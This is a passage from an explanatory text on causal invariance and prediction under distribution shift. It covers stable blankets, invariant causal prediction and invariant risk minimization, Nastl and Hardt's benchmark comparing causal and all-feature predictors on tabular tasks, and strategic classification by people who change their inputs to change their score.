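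In the fever example, the stable blanket contains X₁, temperature and dose if doctors ignore the infection when choosing the dose, but only X₁ if they respond to the infection.

The inputs left after the second step form the largest invariant set, and those the third step drops would not improve the prediction. Kühne and colleagues prove that, in every environment, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest risk of all predictors that use only inputs from this set. Since the set includes the parents, the stable-blanket predictor is at least as accurate as the parents-only one. This is consistent with the earlier minimax theorem for the parents, which allows every other input to change.

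Identifying the stable blanket from a graph depends on having the right graph. In a light tunnel experiment, Kühne and colleagues predicted a target based on the reading of one infrared sensor. According to the device's partial graph, the lamp settings were the only stable inputs. But the sensor readings were still related to one another after accounting for the lamp settings, perhaps because background light affected all of them. If so, readings from a second position in the tunnel also belong to the stable blanket. Predictors that included these readings had lower errors in the reference environment.

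*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the definition to such cases. An input that shares a hidden cause with Y can belong to the stable blanket even if neither affects the other. The main construction assumes that the environment does not directly affect Y or any variable linked to Y through a chain of hidden common causes. For some graphs, no invariant set exists. If the graph has feedback loops, Xiang treats variables that affect one another as a single unit.

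### When using all the stable information is not optimal

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, divide the inputs into mutable ones, whose mechanisms may change, and stable ones, whose mechanisms do not. They consider predictors of the form

E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)],

where x_M stands for the mutable inputs and x_S′ for some or all of the stable ones. Such a predictor treats the mutable inputs as if somebody had set them to their observed values. In the fever example, it takes into account that the drug lowers temperature, but it does not treat the prescription as a sign of infection.

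Liu and colleagues prove that using the whole stable set, which discards no stable information, is minimax optimal among such predictors under a condition on the graph. Y must have no direct arrow to any descendant of its mutable children, other than the mutable children themselves. When this condition holds, the do-expression reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution given the largest invariant set, so the earlier argument with decoupled distributions applies.

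Kühne and colleagues show that, under the same graphical condition, the stable blanket is minimax optimal among all predictors. Their theorem also requires that, for every possible environment, there is another that differs only by having independent noise in place of Y's mutable children.

The fever example violates the condition when doctors choose the dose based on the infection, because the infection then affects the temperature both directly and through the dose. Liu and colleagues show that, in a graph of this shape, using the whole stable set can be worse than using no inputs.

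To see how, suppose 10% of patients are ill. Without the drug, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a fever. The drug removes every fever. The predictor that uses the whole stable set then gives these probabilities of illness:

| Patient | Predicted probability of illness |
|---|---|
| No drug, fever | 50% |
| No drug, no fever | 1.2% |
| Drug | 10% |

If nobody takes the drug, this predictor has a mean squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.09 for a rule that gives every patient a 10% probability. If a hospital gives the drug to exactly the patients who are ill, each of them gets a predicted probability of only 10%, while healthy patients with a fever get 50%. The predictor's error rises to 0.104 and the constant rule's stays at 0.09, so the constant rule has the lower worst-case risk in this example.

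An example by Kühne and colleagues has the same graph but the opposite result. In medical terms, half of all patients are ill. Without the drug, a patient has a fever exactly when ill, but with the drug, fever wrongly indicates whether a patient is ill in, say, 10% of cases. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor gives everyone a 50% probability of illness and has an error of 0.25. A predictor using both fever and drug has an error of at most 0.09, however doctors prescribe. When the condition fails, the best set depends on the strength of the effects as well as on the graph.

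For these cases, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each candidate set. They prove that they need to consider only environments where each mutable input is a fixed function of its parents. The hospital that treats exactly the ill patients is one such environment. For any given parent values, some value of the mutable input gives the highest expected loss, and choosing the value at random cannot give a higher one. The method trains a small neural network to find the function that gives the highest loss for each set, then selects the set for which that loss is lowest.

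Checking every set soon becomes impractical, so Liu and colleagues group sets that must give the same predictions. Two sets are equivalent if they share some inputs that make the rest of both sets irrelevant to Y. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, grouping reduced about 33.6 million sets to 25,307 groups, and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The savings are smaller if many variables in the graph have more than two neighbours. The method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every mutable mechanism has already changed somewhere in the training data.

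### Selecting features without a known graph

Liu and colleagues first learn the relevant parts of the graph from data. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, look for invariant sets of features without settling on one graph. They have labelled cases from the training environments but only unlabelled inputs from the new one, so they cannot directly test whether Y depends on the inputs in the same way there. Instead, they test for independences among the variables they observe, work out which graphs could have produced the results, and avoid sets of features whose relation to Y might differ in the new environment.

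The method assumes faithfulness, that the new environment does not affect Y directly, and that any independence involving Y in the training environments also holds in the new one. These assumptions are plausible if each environment is a single-gene knockout, since disabling a gene probably affects other genes only through that gene's activity. The method allows hidden confounders.

Magliacane and colleagues also split a predictor's bias in the new environment into two parts. Transfer bias is the difference between the best predictor for the new environment and the old predictor when both use the chosen features. Incomplete-information bias is the difference between the best predictor for the new environment using all features and the best one using only the chosen ones. An invariant set has no transfer bias, but it may leave out useful information.

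In the running example, the all-features predictor has only transfer bias, with a mean square of c²/4 when a constant c is added to the readings of X₂. The parents-only predictor has only incomplete-information bias, with a mean square of 0.5. The two are equal at the earlier threshold, where c is about 1.41, and for smaller shifts the all-features predictor has the lower error. A method that requires zero transfer bias will therefore sometimes discard a feature that would have lowered the error.

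### Invariant causal prediction

With labelled data from several environments, we can test invariance directly. The method that Peters and colleagues call invariant causal prediction uses such tests to find causes of the target. One version has three steps:

1. For every set of inputs, fit a regression of Y to the pooled data.
2. Test whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject the set if they do not.
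3. Return the inputs that all the remaining sets have in common.

If each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an invariant set, the method has at least a 95% chance of returning only direct causes. It returns the inputs common to every set that isn't rejected, and one of the sets it tests is the full set of direct causes. As long as that set isn't rejected, every input returned must be a direct cause. The guarantee depends only on that one test, so we don't need to correct for the number of sets.

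*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the running example. Suppose X₁ and the noise in X₂ both have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. The paper's formulas then give the following best weights and errors.

| Inputs | Weights, variance 1 | Weights, variance 4 | Error, variance 1 | Error, variance 4 |
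|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only X₁ has the same weight and the same error in both environments, so with enough data the method returns X₁.

The method often returns no inputs. One reason is that the environments may not disturb the causes of Y. If they differ only in the mechanism of X₂, the distribution of Y is the same in all of them, so the empty set passes the test. The method keeps only inputs that appear in every passing set, so it then keeps none. This always happens with data from a single environment. Small samples have a similar effect because weak tests reject few sets, and each additional set that passes can only shrink the result.

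The result can also be empty because two invariant sets share no inputs, as *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) points out. For example, latitude affects exposure to the sun, which affects skin damage. If regions differ only in latitude, the rate of damage is stable given latitude and also given exposure, so each input forms an invariant set by itself.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* instead takes the union of all minimally invariant sets, meaning invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set. In this example, the union contains both latitude and exposure. The paper proves that the union is itself invariant and contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. The union is still empty if the distribution of Y never changes, because the empty set is then the only minimally invariant set.

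Invariant causal prediction is cautious about which inputs it calls causes, and this can make its predictions less accurate. If only X₁ shifts in the running example, the surviving sets are X₁ alone and X₁ with X₂. The method returns only X₁, dropping X₂, an effect that would have halved the error. For prediction, we could instead use the most accurate surviving set. The stabilized regression of Pfister and colleagues averages the predictors from several sets that are both stable and accurate, which makes the result less sensitive to a mistake in any one test.

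Kühne and colleagues adapt stabilized regression to yes-or-no targets. In their light-tunnel experiment, the method used data from three training environments to select the lamp settings and the readings from the second position, without being given a causal graph. However, they warn that a set of features that is invariant in training may not stay invariant later, even with unlimited training data. Like anchor regression, the method cannot protect against a kind of shift that is absent from the training data.

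### Invariant risk minimization

Selecting inputs makes little sense for images, where the same pixel may show an animal in one picture and grass in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes learning features from the raw inputs. A function Φ computes the features, and a classifier with weights β uses them to predict the label. The method chooses both to minimise the average risk over the training environments,

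min over Φ and β of (1/m) Σ_e R_e(Φ, β),

subject to the condition that β has the lowest possible risk in each of the m environments, given Φ. In the preceding table, X₁ satisfies this condition because its best weight is always 1. X₁ and X₂ together do not, because their best weights differ between the environments.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice researchers replace the condition with a penalty:

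(1/m) Σ_e [R_e(Φ, β) + λ ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖²].

The gradient ∇_β R_e measures how the risk in environment e changes with the classifier's weights. It is zero at the best weights for that environment, so a large λ favours features for which the same weights are nearly optimal in every environment.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse this objective in a model with two kinds of hidden features. Each feature is normally distributed around an average that depends on the label. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for environmental features, such as the background of a photograph. The goal is the optimal invariant predictor, which uses all the invariant features and nothing else. In their main description, the label causes the invariant features, so this predictor does not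 have to be based on causes of the label.

Suppose the label y is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background has two features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. Their averages are 2y and y in the first environment, but y and 2y in the second. The best weight for a single normally distributed feature is twice its average for cows divided by its variance. For greenness, this weight is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so greenness fails the condition. Brightness also fails it.

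The sum of the two features has an average of 3y and a variance of 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both. The sum satisfies the condition and lowers the training risk, so the method will use it. If the background averages are −2y and −y in a later environment, the sum will point to the wrong animal most of the time. Adding a third training environment where both averages are y would rule out the sum and every other useful combination of the two background features.

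Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general result when the raw inputs are a linear function of the hidden features. Apart from special coincidences, the method recovers the optimal invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. If there are as many or fewer, a predictor that also uses environmental features satisfies the condition and has a lower risk, so the method selects it. In some cases, a predictor that uses only environmental features satisfies the condition and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

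This requirement is hard to meet for photographs because their backgrounds can vary in many ways. The theory in *Invariant Risk Minimization* also requires many environments, and more of them as the representation gains parameters. The paper reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, but it offers no guarantee for nonlinear features.

For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the optimal invariant predictor near the training data and behaves like ordinary risk minimisation elsewhere. This barely raises the penalty, because almost no training cases lie in the second region. With 1,000 environmental features, their formula lets this predictor differ from the optimal invariant one on fewer than one training case in 30 trillion. In a sufficiently different environment, its predictions match those of ordinary risk minimisation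 on almost every case. If the environmental features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong nearly all the time.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and has a nearly optimal penalised objective, but not that training a real network would produce it. Because such predictors exist, a low penalty in training is no evidence that a predictor will remain invariant in distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that related methods have the same weakness, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

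Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version can also miss the intended invariance in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated the method. This can make it less accurate in new environments than ordinary risk minimisation. They attribute this failure to the gap between the full condition and the practical version, which considers only linear classifiers on top of the features. Even when the method finds the right invariance, it can select a suboptimal predictor because the loss varies between environments. These problems occur even with unlimited data, and sampling error makes them worse.

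### Newer estimators

Invariant causal prediction has to test every set of inputs, which soon takes too long. Wang and colleagues propose a method for linear models, called NegDRO, that avoids this search. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the environments' risks, where the weights add up to 1 but each may be as low as −γ. With two environments, this is the same as minimising

R_max + γ(R_max − R_min),

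where R_max and R_min are the higher and lower of the two risks. As γ grows, the method insists on equal risks and picks the most accurate predictor that has them.

In the running example, let s be the variance of both X₁ and the noise in X₂. The risk of the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

(1 − b)² + s[(1 − a − b)² + b²].

If s is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the two risks are equal only when the expression in square brackets is zero. This requires b = 0 and a = 1, the causal weights.

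Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient methods find the causal weights under conditions that ensure no other predictor has equal risks. The environments must differ through disturbances added to the inputs. Two environments can be enough for any number of inputs, and computing time grows polynomially rather than exponentially. The method also allows hidden confounding between the target and its causes.

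The condition on the environments is essential. Suppose X₁ has variance 1 and the noise in X₂ has variance 4 at one hospital, and these variances are swapped at the other. The predictor 2X₁/3 + X₂/6 then has an error of 0.83 at both hospitals, below the causal predictor's error of 1, so NegDRO with a very large γ would keep X₂. Invariant causal prediction would still return X₁ with enough data, because it compares only the best-fitting predictor for each set of inputs, and that predictor's error differs between the hospitals for every set except X₁ alone.

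Another recent method addresses uncertainty about which kind of invariance to require. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three conditions on the learned features:

- The features are independent of the environment given the label, as in an anticausal task.
- The label is independent of the environment given the features, as in a causal task with confounded inputs.
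- The features are independent of the environment without conditioning on anything, as in a third structure where a hidden variable affects both the label and some of the inputs.

Enforcing the wrong condition can remove useful information. The method therefore measures how badly the features violate each condition while training them to predict the label, and gradually puts more weight on the condition they can best satisfy. The objective must include prediction because a constant feature is independent of everything and so trivially meets the first and third conditions.

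Behnam and Wang prove that the method identifies which of the three structures is right, given enough data and environments that vary enough to distinguish them. The proof assumes that one of the three generated the data. But in the hospital records they use as their opening example, symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each follow a different structure, and there may be no single condition that suits such a mixture.

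## Tests on real data with natural shifts

The theory gives the conditions under which a predictor built on causes has the smallest worst-case risk. To find out how often real shifts meet these conditions, researchers have compared predictors across hospitals, regions and social groups. The differences between these environments are natural shifts, meaning that no experimenter created them.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, did well in early large comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods designed for new environments. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a collection of prediction tasks with tabular data. Shifts in tabular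 data had received little attention, although credit scoring and medical diagnosis rely on such data. Again, no specialised method consistently beat ordinary training.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests the advice to predict from causes more directly than those studies do, because it compares sets of features rather than training methods.

### Sixteen tasks

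Nastl and Hardt used 14 yes-or-no prediction tasks from TableShift and two from earlier work. For each task, they trained models in one or more environments, which they call domains, and tested them in those domains and in a new one. The table lists the domains and the number of features in each set.

| Task | Training domains → test domain | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
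| Food stamps | Other US regions → East South Central | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Income | Other US regions → New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public health coverage | Without → with a disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Unemployment | High school diploma → no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | Other US regions → South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | White → other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | Under or normal weight → overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
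| College completion | Some types of institution → others | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| Correct answers (ASSISTments) | About 700 schools → 10 schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Length of intensive-care stay | Other insurance → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital mortality | Other insurance → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital readmission | Other admissions → emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
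| Lead in children's blood | Higher → lower family income | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care → longer | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Use of health care | Public → private insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
| Poverty | US citizens → non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

Nobody knows the true causal graph for these tasks, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal set includes the causal features, those that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect it. They called a feature anticausal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

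In the diabetes task, the four causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The anticausal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke. Health insurance is also anticausal, since the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get it.

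For each of the three main feature sets, Nastl and Hardt trained 23 kinds of model on the eight tasks with several usable training domains and 12 kinds on the other eight. The models ranged from tree ensembles and neural networks to methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings of each kind, which made 42,000 models in total, and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains.

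They measured accuracy in both domains and the difference between the two, which they call the shift gap:

shift gap = accuracy in the test domain − accuracy in the training domains.

A negative gap means the model became less accurate. A model can have a small gap because it was inaccurate from the start, so the gap is useful only alongside the accuracies.

### All features did best

Models with all the features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. Some of these results are statistical ties, so the causal features were never clearly better, but they were not always clearly worse. The arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the causal ones in every task.

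The size of the advantage varied widely. Out-of-domain accuracy differed across the feature sets by at most about one percentage point in the diabetes task and by roughly 20 points in the income task.

Using only causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones. Causal features had the smaller gap only for hospital mortality, where the model using them predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The gap for a constant prediction depends only on how common that outcome is in each domain, so the smaller gap here is not evidence of a stable mechanism.

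Models with only causal features made essentially this constant guess in seven of the 16 tasks. Those features may still have contained useful information. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes and a risk factor doubles the chance to 26%. The best yes-or-no guess is "no" with or without the risk factor, so knowing about it doesn't change the accuracy.

Nastl and Hardt also checked balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, and reached the same conclusions. Always guessing the same class scores 0.5, and even the best diabetes models scored only slightly more. Comparing predicted probabilities would be a more sensitive test of whether the causes carry stable information, and doctors and lenders often need probabilities.

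The results for anticausal features are harder to reconcile with the advice to avoid them. In the five tasks with anticausal features, models that used only those features did no better in domain than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. As the earlier example of a proxy showed, a feature that is useless by itself can still improve predictions when combined with others.

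### Learning methods and discovery algorithms

A model can also learn from data which patterns are invariant. Nastl and Hardt tested invariant risk minimization and four related methods in the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of the five methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. Their accuracy was usually between that of standard models trained on causal features and that of standard models trained on arguably causal features, and was often indistinguishable from one of the two. The methods may have found similar features, or they may just have predicted poorly.

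Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one feature in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, did so in four of 14, and a variant that allows hidden confounders did so in one of 14.

Some of the features the algorithms selected were not causes. For unemployment, the PC algorithm selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year. Occupation can affect the risk of unemployment, but working fewer weeks is a result of it. In every task where an algorithm selected any features, the arguably causal features predicted better than the ones it selected.

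### Checks on the feature labels

Sorting the features relied on judgement, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mainly to check how much those judgements affected the results. One at a time, they removed causal features and added other features to the arguably causal set. With one exception, no reduced causal set predicted better out of domain than the full set of features. The enlarged sets did about as well as the arguably causal set or better.

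They also drew 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. If some unknown subset were much more robust than the rest, a random search might find it regardless of how the features were labeled. Apart from a few subsets in the ASSISTments task, none significantly outperformed the full set.

This is good evidence that a single wrong label does not explain the result, but the search was far from exhaustive, since the 25 diabetes features alone have about 33.6 million subsets. Nastl and Hardt also tuned the models for random subsets less, trying only four kinds of model with ten settings each.

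The task in ASSISTments, an online learning tool, is to predict whether a student will answer a problem correctly at the first attempt. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not support selecting causal features. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. Schools may teach skills in different orders, so that a problem that is easy at one school is hard at another. The relation between the skill and the answer would then change between schools.

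### Why the causes did not win

Nastl and Hardt do not think their results contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data, and that researchers who recommend causal methods should provide real benchmarks where these methods succeed. The assumptions could fail in several ways, which the study cannot fully separate.

The strict definition of "causal" left out many likely causes. For income, the causal set contains only age, gender, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are classed as only arguably causal, because income can affect them too. A model without job information is therefore very different from the theorem's predictor, which uses all of the target's direct causes (its parents) and nothing else. The arguably causal set is closer to containing all the parents, but it may also include effects of the target.

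Some non-causal features were probably proxies for causes missing from the data. Removing employer-provided insurance from the income task significantly lowered out-of-domain accuracy. This insurance does not determine income, but it provides information about a person's job. In the hypertension task, a person's state of residence played a similar role because it provides information about social and economic conditions. *When Shift Happens* (2025) also attributes problems under distribution shift to confounding.

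The choice of domains can itself create a missing cause. The hypertension models were trained only on people of normal weight or below, then tested on heavier people. Obesity raises the risk of hypertension, but the models could not learn its effect because no one in the training data was obese. Even if the biological mechanism were the same in both groups, the risk for a given age, sex and smoking history would differ between them.

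The mechanism that produces the target may also differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. They note that social scientists generally do not expect causal relationships to be universal.

**Mild shifts.** When effects and correlates change only a little, the information they add helps prediction more than the shift hurts it, as in the earlier calculations for bounded shifts. Nastl and Hardt confirmed this in simulations with causes, effects, correlates and confounders. They shifted one part of the model at a time, by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all features worked best except when a strong shift affected only the anticausal features, in which case causal features did better.

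Some of the shifts in the real data were large. The study's label-shift scores appear to be squared differences in how common the target is. If so, the share of people with public health coverage differed by about 41 percentage points between the two domains, and the share above the poverty task's income threshold by about 27 points. But the target's frequency can change a lot without any change in the mechanisms behind its effects. The study's scores for changes in P(Y|X) are not enough to tell whether those mechanisms changed, because they range from 0.01 to about 47 billion and are hard to compare between tasks with such different features.

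**Reweighted domains.** Nastl and Hardt suggest one more explanation, which is that the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. Suppose the new distribution q is the old distribution p with a positive weight w for each combination of inputs:

q(x, y) = w(x) p(x, y).

Summing over y gives q(x) = w(x) p(x), and dividing one equation by the other gives q(y | x) = p(y | x). The best predictor that uses all the features is therefore the same in both domains, whether or not those features are causes. A flexible model with enough data can approximate this predictor, so there is no reason to leave out any features.

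Nastl and Hardt state this for reweightings in general, but it holds only if the weights do not depend on y. In the earlier medical test example, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% gives ill and healthy people different weights, which changes the best yes-or-no rule. The explanation therefore covers covariate shift but not label shift.

Evidence from tabular data suggests that changes in P(Y|X) deserve more attention. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues used tabular examples to call for a clearer language for describing shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 shifts between places in US data on income, mobility and public health coverage. It attributes the focus on changes in P(X) to their dominance in image and language tasks. It argues that when P(Y|X) changes, the old data may contain little information about the new population,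 and that extra information about each place can help make up for missing variables. This fits an explanation based on missing causes, under which dropping features worsens the problem.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Critics of such comparisons argue that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of ignoring spurious correlations, which are associations with the target that are liable to change. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data. If the new data reversed a correlation that some models used, those models should do better than the others on familiar data and worse on new data, which would break the pattern.

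To illustrate the problem, Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that labels every animal on green grass a cow. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of training pictures, and a model that uses only the animal's shape is right 80% of the time. A model that uses only the background is more accurate as long as the background matches in more than 80% of test pictures. If the match rate falls to 85%, the correlation has shifted, but ignoring the background would still lower accuracy. If it falls to 20%, the background model is wrong 80% of the time.

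Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited leading data sets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They list the few that did not show it and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build new ones.

Nastl and Hardt's results follow the same general pattern, since the feature set that did best in the training domains also did best in the new one. The criticism therefore limits what we can infer from these results about shifts that reverse the relation between the target and its effects.

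Whether this makes a benchmark misspecified depends on its purpose. Testing whether a method can ignore an unstable feature requires a benchmark where relying on that feature hurts performance. But if we are choosing a model for a new state or hospital, we also need to know how often such harm occurs, and a benchmark where ordinary training performs best is evidence about that. If we excluded every such benchmark, we could never discover that harmful shifts are rare. The 16 tasks are not a random sample of the places where people use predictive models, though, so we cannot use them to estimate how often harmful shifts occur.

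Average accuracy can also hide failures on some of the people or images in a test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search widely used benchmarks for subsets of test cases where accuracy on the line no longer holds. It finds such subsets and reports that the cases in them share recognisable features. Because the method looks for these subsets, their existence alone does not show how common the problem is, but it does show that high average accuracy is not enough to rule out failures for a particular group.

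### Cases where causal methods helped

Nastl and Hardt point to image classification as an area with more promising results. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, trained a network to separate stable features from spurious ones by making the two groups independent given the label. At test time, the classifier used only the stable features.

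They tested it on two sets of real images. Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations. For Spurious PACS, they combined photographs, cartoons and paintings so that artistic style predicted whether the subject was urban, and they reversed this link between two of the domains. The table gives the average accuracy over the unseen domains and the accuracy on the worst one, both in per cent.

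| Method | Spurious PACS, average | Spurious PACS, worst | Terra Incognita, average | Terra Incognita, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.2 | 31.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 54.7 | 30.3 | 38.9 | 32.6 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 58.5 | 37.7 | 47.8 | 39.9 |
| Salaudeen and Koyejo's method | 63.4 | 62.3 | 49.2 | 40.4 |

The large gain in the worst domain of Spurious PACS shows that the method can help when a misleading correlation reverses. Standard training did worse than a coin flip there. But the researchers created this reversal by choosing which pictures to combine, so the result doesn't measure how often such reversals occur naturally.

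The shift in Terra Incognita is natural, but the gain over Group DRO in the worst location was only half a point, well within the margin of error. Salaudeen and Koyejo also classify this data set as one where the spurious features add no information about the label beyond what the stable features contain. In theory, ordinary training should then be enough, so the gain over ordinary training may not come from removing spurious features.

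Nastl and Hardt also cite two medical cases that motivate causal modelling. In the first, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of death and could safely stay at home. Patients with a history of asthma appeared to have a low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would deprive them of that treatment.

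Restricting the model to causes would not solve this problem, because asthma is a cause of the outcome, both directly and through the treatment it leads to. Solving it requires an estimate of the risk without intensive care, which in turn requires a model of how treatment affects survival and data that can identify the effect. The case supports causal reasoning about the decision, but it does not show a parents-only predictor beating an all-features one.

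In the second case, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 to predict hospital deaths, then tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models remained surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this supports causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. A simpler reading is that grouping made the old and new records comparable. Many such measurements are signs of illness rather than causes of death, so the case mainly shows the value of stable measurements.

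None of these cases shows a model that uses only a set of causes outperforming one that uses all available features on tabular data after a natural shift. The retinal-cell experiments described earlier come closer to a success for causal methods, but their results were mixed.

### When a few new cases are available

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often outperforms invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks. Developers usually cannot tell from the training data which features are invariant, and even a correct invariant set may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used. The paper therefore examines what changes when developers have a few labelled cases from that environment.

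In one example, developers apply a skin cancer model to a population with a different range of skin tones. They know that one symptom has a different relation to the disease there, but not whether a second symptom does. They can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then use cases from the new population to choose between them.

For linear regression, the number of new cases needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference between the two models' risks in the new environment. With a set of k candidate models, enough old data and limits on how far the inputs shift, a suitable method needs a number of new cases proportional to

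log(k) / Δ.

Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin. With a margin of 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 cases rather than about 100.

The running example shows why large shifts make the choice easier. If a new instrument adds 1 to every reading of X₂, the all-features error is 0.75 and the parents-only error is 1, so the margin is 0.25. If it adds 4, the all-features error rises to 4.5 and the margin to 3.5. By the formula, choosing between the models then takes about one-fourteenth as many new cases. When the two errors are almost equal, a small sample cannot show which model is better, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

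## People who change their inputs to change their score

A predictor can itself cause a distribution shift, unlike in the previous section, where the environments changed for unrelated reasons. When a bank publishes its scoring rule, for example, applicants have a reason to change whatever the rule rewards. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Changing a cause of repayment changes both the applicant's score and their chance of repaying, while changing an effect or a non-causal correlate changes only the score.

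### Best responses, gaming and improvement

In the standard model, the decision-maker publishes a rule f, and each person with features x then chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where c is the cost of making the change. This choice is the person's best response. The same rule can have very different results in two populations if their costs differ.

Early work assumed that changing an input never changes the target, so it treated every change as gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) adds a causal model that determines how each change affects the target. In its example, a software company scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to raise their score also become more skilled if contributing makes people better programmers. But if skilled programmers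 just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the score without improving skill.

Gaming means changing inputs so that the score rises but the target does not, and improvement means changing them so that the target itself rises. The formal definition of Miller and colleagues compares averages:

I(f) = E[Y after everyone's best response] − E[Y].

A rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. This classification is coarse and applies to whole rules rather than single actions. A rule counts as incentivising improvement even if it leads people to improve a little and fake a lot, and a rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming. We therefore also need to know how far the score drifts from the target.

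### The cost of faking

In the running example, Y = X₁ + e₁ and X₂ = Y + e₂. Suppose a person can raise X₁ by d₁ with effort d₁²/2. This also raises Y and X₂ by d₁. The person can also fake X₂, raising it by d₂ with effort k·d₂²/2 without affecting Y. A small k means that faking takes little effort.

Under the all-features rule, (X₁ + X₂)/2, the real change adds d₁ to the score, half of it through each input, and faking adds d₂/2. The person maximises

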